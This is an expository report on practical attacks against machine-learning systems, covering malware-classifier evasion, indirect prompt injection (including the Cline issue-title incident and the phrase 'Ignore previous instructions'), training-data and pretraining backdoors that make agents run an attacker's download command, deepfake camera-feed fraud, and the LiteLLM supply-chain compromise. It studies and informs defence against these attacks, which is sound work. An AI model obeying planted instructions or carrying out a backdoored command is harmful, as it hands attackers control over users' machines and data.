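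The researchers found that the software turned each file into about 7,000 measurements, many of which depended on *strings*, the pieces of readable text inside a program. They also found that the vendor had given special treatment to a short list of program families, apparently to correct earlier mistakes. One of these was the online game Rocket League, and the researchers guessed that the model had learned to associate text from the game with safe software.

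To test the guess, they extracted the game's strings and attached them to the end of Mimikatz, a hacking tool that steals passwords. Its score rose from −852 to 999. Text at the end of a file does not change what the program does, so Mimikatz still worked. The same method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019. Of 384 malicious files in a wider sample, 88.54% passed as harmless when the researchers attached the text several times.

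*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's official warning about the flaw, reports a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. It describes the effort for an attacker as low at either rate. Finding the weakness took skilled reverse engineering, but anyone could then reuse it with almost no work by attaching the text to another file.

The vendor released a patch three days after the flaw became public. It added checks for tampering and removed the measurements that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still manipulate the remaining ones enough to evade the classifier, and Skylight Cyber reported in September 2019 that the trick still worked on the home edition. These were researchers' tests, and neither account describes criminals using the method. The case still shows how little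 effort evasion can take, because a guess about a video game was enough even though the researchers had the model and everything else a gradient method requires.

### Packing and borrowed programs

Malware authors also hide the whole program by *packing* it, which means compressing or encrypting it inside a new program that restores the original in memory when it runs. A detector that examines only the stored file analyzes mostly the wrapper. Blocking every packed file would also block legitimate software that developers pack to make it smaller or harder to copy. Skylight Cyber notes that packers can make malware undetectable, but that the extra unpacking stage complicates the attack and causes compatibility problems.

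A technique similar to packing won the malware track of the same contest series in 2020. Contestants had to disguise 50 malicious programs without breaking them. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners, Ceschin and colleagues, embedded each program in another one, and that all 50 got past every detector. One of those detectors, which had extra protection against attackers who probe it, had won the defensive half of the contest and stopped 77% of the malware submitted overall.

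Kaspersky's entry in the 2021 malware track comes closer to a direct comparison, because the same team tried both approaches. The team first trained its own neural network on a public collection of malware measurements, used gradients to compute changes that made the network classify malicious files as safe, and altered the files to match. The altered files fooled other models that the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. The sixth was a weak detector that almost any change could defeat.

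The team then switched to making malicious files resemble a harmless Windows program, part by part. This earned about 180 points, enough for second place, before the files were checked to see if they still worked. Some no longer behaved like the originals, and the team finished sixth. The contest is an imperfect test of how well gradients work, since several detectors also flagged ordinary programs such as Notepad and may have resisted attack partly by flagging files indiscriminately. It does show that a program has to keep running after the attacker has changed it, a difficulty that image attacks largely avoid.

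### Facebook's four layers

Contest detectors stand alone, whereas a large service puts several defences in front of its classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe what happens to a spammer who tries to post a pornographic image with a link on Facebook. There are four layers:

- *Automation* looks for scripts and bots. It blocks rapid, repeated requests, including the queries that a search for a perturbation would need.
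- *Access* checks whether whoever is posting obtained the account legitimately, or is using a fake account, a hijacked one or a stolen access token.
- *Activity* looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users.
- *Application* examines the content itself, with classifiers for nudity, hate speech and the like. This is the layer that most research papers attack.

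Any layer can stop the post, so the spammer has to get through all four. Suppose, for illustration, that the spammer has a 50% chance of passing each layer and that the layers are independent. The chance of passing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A perfect perturbation on the image would raise the chance at the last layer to 100%, but the overall chance only to 12.5%. In reality the layers are not independent. An account that looks slightly suspicious at the access layer may face a tighter limit on its activity later, even if it isn't blocked.

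Spammers also get poor feedback. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may bring a ban, a removal, a puzzle to solve or no response at all. Spam also earns very little per post, so spammers have to post in bulk, which the first three layers are good at detecting. Someone who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch but has little to gain financially. This reasoning covers spammers who want money, but it is less reassuring about a person who wants to get one particular image past the filter from a genuine account, because that person passes the first three layers without any deception.

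Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 exchange between researchers and practitioners about much the same point. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that computing an adversarial example "is not the expensive part", but building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common trace is. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, replied that the research had only ever aimed to show that some kinds of model are much less secure than others, not to defeat a whole antivirus product. Both can be right, since Berlin was talking about mass attacks on a product and Biggio about weaknesses in a model.

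### Instructions planted in text

Prompt injection is a newer form of hand-made evasion that targets language models. A model that summarises a web page or sorts email receives its operator's instructions and the outside text together, and it cannot reliably identify which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore write a command into the page or email, and the model may follow it. The attack is called *indirect* prompt injection when the command arrives in material that the model processes for somebody else. The attacker needs a place to put the text, but no access to the model and often no queries.

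Most planted instructions are crude. In a March 2026 report, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed examples from live websites. It classed 85.2% of the methods for getting round a model's safeguards as social engineering, such as claiming special authority or presenting the command as a compliance test. The text was in plain view in 37.8% of cases. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce something irrelevant, such as the word "cabbage" five million times on one site.

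Google's security researchers searched billions of public web pages and also found mainly experiments and pranks, according to *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026). But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Such searches probably undercount subtler attacks, because a carefully worded instruction might not match what they look for. Google looked for known attacks, and the security company Forcepoint, in a parallel study, looked for phrases like "Ignore previous instructions", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

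Some uses are plainly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it, some in invisible text and others encoded or translated into several languages. In October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw fraudsters send false invoices for about $88,000 to companies' financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invisible instruction in the emails for any AI agent that might read them. The fraudsters had added it to an ordinary invoice scam aimed at people, so trying it took very little extra work.

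The malicious purpose is clear in both cases, but the effect on the AI is not. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a page getting past a working advertisement reviewer, and an invoice scam can succeed by fooling only the human reader. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. These demonstrations showed that the attacks can work on real products, but not that criminals were using them.

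An intrusion at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, is better evidence that a planted instruction can do damage outside a laboratory. In December 2025, the company set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone with a free account could post on its public code repository. The agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline on 1 January 2026 that a report's title could contain instructions for the agent (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). When Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, the agent obeyed every time. Cline did not act until Khan published the flaw on 9 February.

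By then somebody else had used it. Bargury recovered a deleted report of 28 January whose title told the agent to install a "helper" before continuing (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). The wording closely followed Khan's test copy, which had been publicly visible. Code running in the agent's environment could tamper with stored files that the nightly release process would later load, and that process held the keys for publishing new versions. When Cline replaced its keys after Khan's disclosure, it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, an unknown person used the still-valid key to publish an altered release, which stayed available for about eight hours, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

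The evidence linking the planted title to the stolen key is strong but circumstantial, because the scripts the intruder ran are gone. The motive is less certain. The altered release only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, and Bargury concludes from the account's other activity that its owner was a bug hunter. Still, the release was unauthorised and reached users' machines, and the same key would have let the intruder send them malware.

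## Attacks on training data, input feeds and stored records

The instruction planted at Cline worked because a stranger could write text that the company's agent would later read. Attackers can similarly tamper with the datasets that developers train models on, the live feed from a camera or sensor, and the databases that hold records before and after a model uses them. These targets require very different levels of access. Anyone with a bank card can reach some training data, and the owner of a phone controls what its camera appears to record, but tampering with a hospital's archive usually takes a password or a break-in.

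### Buying expired web addresses

For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures later, and a picture may have changed in the meantime. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe how an outsider could exploit this. The attacker searches the list for expired domain names, buys the ones that host the most images per dollar, and serves altered pictures from the old addresses. The captions stay the same, so the attacker looks for addresses whose captions suit the purpose.

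At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of each dataset that Carlini and colleagues priced. For LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images. An attack can succeed with far fewer. When they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. They also bought some of the expired domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

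The $60 estimate is now mostly out of date. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Users can check the hashes and discard any image that differs from the original. However, of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless, since websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

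### Timing edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot software copies the article, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

The English Wikipedia's snapshots begin on the 1st and 20th of each month and take nearly a day. The software works through articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article:

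expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time it reached the article last time − start of last snapshot)

If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article at 9:40, the attacker expects one that begins at 2:00 to reach it at about 11:40. Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually right to within about half an hour. The attacker has to make the edit before the snapshot reaches the article, but not so early that a volunteer has time to undo it. Nearly a third of the corrections they studied took more than an hour, so an attacker has some room for error.

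Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. The attack costs almost no money. But the researchers did not vandalise Wikipedia. They calculated these figures from past edits and did not account for the bans that would follow thousands of bad edits. Bans are much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to alter a few dozen articles. Wikipedia could make the attack far harder to time by copying articles in random order. The researchers calculated that doing this over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles, if volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch an edit and the attacker does not repeat it.

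They also searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match was a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement.

### The 250-document backdoor

Researchers used to assume that poisoning a language model required a fixed share of its training text, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share hardly mattered. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

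Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document opened with ordinary prose, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger is called a *backdoor*. A hundred documents were too few to install it. With 250, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

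In fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a trained model with a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Outsiders can rarely tamper with fine-tuning data, though, because developers usually collect it privately or buy it from contractors.

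The experiments leave out several steps of a real attack. The gibberish backdoor is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. A different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They also put the poison directly into the training data. Anthropic's account of the study considers getting text into the dataset the attacker's main difficulty, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

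### Getting text through the filters

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that difficulty for a spammer who posts comments on other people's websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. On private copies of those pages, they swapped the comments for poisoned ones. They then processed the pages with the software that prepares Dolma 3, an open training set. The step that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries the poison into the training set is therefore

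0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker skipped such pages and every comment section accepted the post, about 6,300 comments would be enough, which a spam bot could easily post.

That price still does not apply to the 250-document backdoor, because the documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Gibberish is also more likely to be removed before training. Some developers first have a language model rewrite web text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

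Claims planted in training data can lose much of their effect when a model is later fine-tuned on clean data. Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model retained more of the bias, so in this experiment lasting bias was harder to plant in larger models.

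### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into agents that issue commands on a user's computer, using only clean data in every later stage of training. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic". Such paths can occur naturally on a target company's machines, so the attacker does not have to plant anything there.

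Hu and colleagues gave each test request to each agent 32 times. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower, but an attacker may need only one success among many users.

The largest model's rate depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents. It was 92.7% when they stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software repair, but only 3.2% when they imitated conversations between a user and an agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not remove a false belief. This might also explain why the bias towards Citroen faded, if the clean conversations happened to correct it, but nobody has tested that.

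That much poison, roughly 500,000 documents, would be hard to place. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of punctuation marks as the trigger, and the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced a rate of only 0.8%, so chance evidently plays a large part at this level.

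The 2,500 documents were short and together held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. A similar volume of poisoned text made raw models produce gibberish reliably, but made a finished agent produce a dangerous command only occasionally. The experiments differ in trigger, behaviour and later training, and any of these could explain the different results. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor in an unfinished model and should not be quoted as the number needed for poisoning in general.

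The share of poison does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than an unpoisoned one. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned fraction of the training data, and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. Adding clean data lowers ε, so it should dilute this kind of attack in the way that earlier researchers had assumed for all poisoning.

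### Whether poisoning is realistic

Raff and colleagues judged in 2023 that poisoning was "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge of a system and "impractical" for those with full knowledge. They calculated risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost to the victim. They expected the cost to be large but the probability to be near zero, so they put the risk near zero too. They argued that careful evaluations had often found poisoning ineffective, and that a company can check who labels its data and can return to a version of the data from before such attacks became widely known. They also argued that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would probably do better to spend the effort elsewhere.

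The last of these holds up least well today. At least for the simpler goals, an attacker may need only a thousand images or a few hundred documents. Raff and colleagues were also thinking mainly of an attacker who alters images or labels that a company has already collected. They accepted that an attacker might poison the source instead, but thought this would be considerably harder. It may be easier when a developer collects data from the open web, since buying a domain or posting a comment requires no access to the developer's systems. Returning to an older version of the data is also a weaker remedy for such a developer, who may have no version known to be clean. Lee (2026) notes in *Inference-Layer Security* that changing what a deployed model has learned requires costly retraining.

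The record of real attacks supports the judgement of Raff and colleagues. They found no real case of outsiders poisoning a model by technical means, and Carlini and colleagues searched and found none either. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, the researchers supplied all the poisoned data. The best-known real case was a crude one in 2016, when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. Raff and colleagues left Tay out of their case studies because people had poisoned it by hand, which seems a poor reason if the question is whether anyone poisons models.

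The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence here than for phishing pages or malware, because a good backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger. The 2023 rating of "unrealistic" still looks about right for attacks by outsiders on a company that trains a small model on its own labelled records, but "unproven" would be fairer for a developer that trains on the web.

### The tax-invoice fraud

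Criminals have attacked input feeds. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a case from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue in which two people in China deceived the Shanghai tax office's face-recognition service. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million.

The fraud combined a fake video with an invoice scam. According to Raff and colleagues, the attackers stole photographs of other people and used deepfake software to make the faces respond as a living person would. According to PromptRiskDB, which republishes the ATLAS case, they used a virtual camera app to send the prepared video to the tax system in place of the camera's picture. The service accepted the face, which let the attackers use the tax system under the victim's identity. They set up a shell company and sent invoices through the system to supposed clients. Raff and colleagues say the government received the invoices,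 so the accounts disagree about who lost the money.

AVID files the case under adversarial examples, but none of these accounts mentions anyone optimising a change against the face-recognition model. The attackers made a convincing fake and delivered it through a feed they controlled. The attack was therefore a hand-made evasion, like blurring a logo on a phishing page, but far more profitable, with $77 million at stake.

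The method still worked in a test seven years after the fraud began. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, December 2025) describes an exercise by staff of iProov, a company that sells face verification. KYC ("know your customer") is the identity check that banks and similar businesses run on new clients. The team combined widely available face-swap software with a virtual camera and passed the checks under a false identity in a test environment. PromptRiskDB notes that they could then have caused the victim financial harm, but they stopped there. SecurityBrief US quotes iProov's chief scientist on an "explosion in attack vectors" over the previous year. iProov has an interest in saying so, and the exercise is evidence that the attack is possible, not that it is common.

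### Why replacing the feed is easier than fooling the camera

An attacker who uses a physical perturbation to deceive a face-recognition camera has the same problems as the researchers who put stickers on road signs. Many services also run a *liveness check*, which requires the user to turn their head or make some other movement to show that a real person is present. *ProjAttacker*, which proposes projecting a pattern of light onto the attacker's face, notes that earlier physical attacks often failed this check and that attackers struggled to use them to impersonate more than one person. Masks made to look like human skin were hard to produce and awkward to pass from one user to another.

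An attacker who replaces the feed avoids nearly all of this. The frames do not pass through a lens, so the attacker does not have to allow for printing or lighting, and can inspect the frames before sending them. The attacker also does not have to keep the change within a limit ε, because there is no genuine picture to compare it with. The attacker can simply send the victim's face, which the model is meant to accept, and impersonating someone else requires a new photograph instead of a new mask. SecurityBrief US reports that deepfake tools can now reproduce the facial motion that liveness checks expect, and that a virtual camera also removes some protections that depend on trusting the device's hardware.

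The difficulty of attacking an input feed depends on who owns the device that produces it. When a bank verifies customers through their own phones, the people it is checking control the feed. A car or CT scanner belongs to the victim, so the attacker has to break in first, which may well account for most of the cost.

Raff and colleagues recommend a remedy that doesn't use machine learning. The tax office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A fake video would then have been useless without the key. But keys can also be stolen, and in-person registration loses much of the convenience that made face recognition attractive.

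### Changing labels and records

Stored data is mainly at risk from insiders and intruders. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, point out that collecting and labelling data is expensive, so many organisations rely on data from elsewhere. This exposes them to outside suppliers as well as to their own staff. (Attackers can also tamper with model files.)

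The simplest attack on stored training data is *label flipping*, in which the attacker changes the labels on examples but not the examples themselves. Suppose a simple classifier detects fatty livers by their average brightness in a scan. Its training data contains five livers labeled "fatty", which measure 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 units, and five labeled "healthy", which measure 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The classifier places its threshold halfway between the two averages, 30 and 60, so any liver below 45 counts as fatty. An insider then relabels the livers at 35 and 40 as healthy. The averages become 25 and about 53.6, and the threshold drops to about 39.3. A patient with a reading of 42 now counts as healthy, although the insider never altered that patient's scan. Real models are more complicated, but label changes near the boundary between two classes work in much the same way.

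A label-flipping attacker needs write access to the labels and some idea of which ones matter, and then has to wait until somebody retrains the model. Smith and Ingram also cite work in which researchers installed a backdoor by changing only the labels. Their examples of label flipping come from academic papers, not criminal cases.

Edits to live records take effect sooner. An intruder in a hospital's archive can alter a scan before the model processes it, as in the 2019 lung-cancer demonstration. The intruder can also alter the finding afterwards, and Raff and colleagues think changing the medical record is considerably easier than tampering with the image. Smith and Ingram likewise think attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than computed perturbations, "assuming cyber access". The same condition limits Schneier's claim.

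Many language model products search a stored collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and have the model answer from them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that a published attack called PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question. The attack takes effect immediately because the model does not need retraining, but it affects only the targeted questions. Its difficulty depends almost entirely on who can add documents. Adding to a company's internal handbook may require an employee's account, while anyone can add to a collection that draws on public web pages.

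### What signatures, logs and rollback do to the cost

Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing each training example together with its label. After a labeller labels an image, software hashes the image and label together and signs the hash with a secret key. Before training, another program recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a pixel or a label after signing, so it would have failed for both relabelled scans in the liver example.

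When records are signed, an intruder who can write to the database must also steal the signing key or alter the records before they are signed. If the key is stored on the same server as the data, whoever breaks into the server may get both, and the signature makes the attack barely harder. If the key is kept somewhere better guarded, the intruder needs a second break-in to steal it.

An attacker can corrupt data before it is signed by poisoning the source or becoming a labeller. A signature doesn't protect against either attack, because it shows only that the data has not changed since it was signed. The usual protection against a dishonest labeller is to give each item to several people. Suppose three people label every image, the majority decides between two possible labels, and honest labellers make independent mistakes 5% of the time. One dishonest labeller's false label then wins only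 if at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. A dishonest labeller working alone on the item would succeed every time. Using three labellers triples the company's labelling work.

Logs of who changed which record make it more likely that the company will identify an insider who edits its data, though they do not prevent the edit. The company can fire an insider, who is also easier to prosecute than a foreign criminal. Investigators can use the logs to work out which other records to distrust. An intruder with an administrator's rights may be able to erase the logs, so they are much more useful on a separate system.

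Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of the data, shortens the life of an attack and can force the attacker to start again. Restoring an archive from a backup is routine, although a doctor may already have acted on the false record. After restoring training data, the developer must also retrain the model. Retraining took little over an hour for the mid-sized image classifiers of Richards and colleagues. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers for their 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and commercial models are far larger.

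Rollback also requires somebody to notice the problem. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general tests before fine-tuning, and the clean model scored 58.3%, so a developer running ordinary evaluations would have had no reason to look further. Hu and colleagues therefore put more trust in checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by asking a person to confirm the risky ones. Such a check can stop the attacker's script even if the developer never finds the poison.

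## Attacks through software packages and model files

A malicious software package or model file can run the attacker's code on any machine that installs or loads it, so it takes effect sooner than poisoned data, which changes what a model learns only once somebody trains on it. A system's *software supply chain* is the set of packages, build tools and model files that it takes from other people and trusts. An attacker who tampers with one of these has to break into the supplier, but not into each victim's network, because the victims download the malicious version themselves.

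### Why installing a package can run someone else's code

Developers build most AI software in Python, largely from free packages they download from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Some packages run a set-up script during installation, and most run code when a program imports them. A package can also include a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so code in that file runs even if the program never uses the package. All this code has the same permissions as the person or service that started it, so it can usually read their files, keys and saved passwords.

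One package can require others, so developers often install software they have never heard of. They can *pin* a package, which means naming the exact version they want. Without a pin, the installer usually fetches the newest version, even if an attacker uploaded it ten minutes ago. LiteLLM is a package for connecting programs to language models, and Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on it. In March 2026, 88% of them did not pin it in a way that would have kept out a malicious release (figures reported in Willison, 2026).

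### Why AI projects hold so many keys

LiteLLM is an open-source project of the company BerriAI. It lets a program use more than a hundred models through one interface. Many companies run it as an *AI gateway*, a server that routes requests from applications to model providers and stores the keys for them. A thief with such a key can use expensive models at the owner's cost. Prashant Kumar of Forcepoint, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), pointed out that compromising this one library gave attackers access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure credentials together. (Attackers can also exploit flaws in a running gateway, without tampering with the package.)

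The machines that build and test AI software can hold even more secrets. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found over 230 secrets available to a single automated test job at BerriAI. They included keys for every model provider that LiteLLM supports, cloud and database credentials, and the password for publishing new versions on PyPI. Software that connects to dozens of providers needs an account with each for testing, so some concentration of secrets is hard to avoid, but this job was a security scan that did not need most of them.

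### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for known flaws. According to its owner, Aqua Security (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and took a privileged access token. Aqua discovered this and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used these to publish a malicious version of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines it ran on.

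LiteLLM's build system used Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that they believe let the attackers take the project's publishing credentials. The project had not pinned Trivy, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment held the credentials as long-lived secrets.

Boost Security found a gap in this account. In every build log its researchers sampled from 19 to 24 March, the system had installed the previous, clean version of Trivy. They suggest that a developer or another job might have fetched the malicious version through a different channel. Trivy remains the likely source because PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the stolen token to it, but the machine from which the token was stolen is unknown.

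On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Its malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards and added a .pth file that ran the code whenever Python started. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables (settings in which developers often keep keys), SSH keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Datadog Security Labs also lists command histories and wallet files among the targets. SiliconANGLE reports that the malware installed a back door that checked for new instructions every 50 minutes.

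A mistake in the malicious code helped expose the attackers. The code started a new Python process, which ran the .pth file again and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that this happened to Callum McMahon, who traced the problem to the newly installed package. Willison relates that McMahon confirmed the finding with help from Anthropic's model Claude, which also suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

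The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, tried to suppress the news. Another user had posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. Boost Security's records show that the attackers closed it 61 minutes later from the chief executive's hijacked account. They then buried it under comments such as "Thanks, that helped!", posted from 123 accounts. Many of these accounts appeared to belong to real developers whose login sessions the attackers had probably stolen. The attackers also made 70 of BerriAI's private code repositories public in just over three minutes.

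### Exposure and victim counts in March

LiteLLM's maintainers say the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until it quarantined the package, which stopped further installations. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI had no apparent reason to act after 40 minutes. It received its first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, ten minutes after the GitHub warning.

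The two download counts are compatible but assume different periods. Hnyk found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over a longer period, or about 780 a minute. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so at 780 downloads a minute, nearly half of installations were fetching the newest version.

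Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package dozens of times a day. Estimates of the number of affected organisations are less reliable still. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but in a summary written by AI. The security company G DATA (2026) credits an August report by CloudSEK, another security company, with revealing which companies the attack had affected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* notes that research groups' estimates vary considerably. These estimates may also include organisations whose keys the malware copied, whether or not anyone used them.

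### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the attack had reached it and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, an update for the SANS Internet Storm Center, calls Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge officially that the campaign had harmed it.

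The amount of data the intruders took is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. They reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. In its public statement, Mercor confirmed a security incident but not these details, according to The Record. Fortune also mentions unconfirmed reports that the intruders obtained customers' datasets and information about the customers' secret AI projects. If those reports are right, the theft of an ordinary software credential exposed material that attackers could not have obtained by perturbing a model's input.

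ownCloud, which makes file-sharing software, also disclosed in the same period that the malicious Trivy release had affected its build systems. It said that no customer data was compromised. Hartman lists two larger companies that the attackers had named as victims but that had not confirmed a breach by 1 April.

### The second compromise, October 2026

Seven months later, somebody compromised LiteLLM again, by a different route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to 27 May, when a developer accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

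On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but the team had given them an unrestricted one belonging to the owner of the GitHub organisation. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could skip the extra identity checks on sensitive actions. The attacker then ran jobs in the company's build system to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens, and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers.

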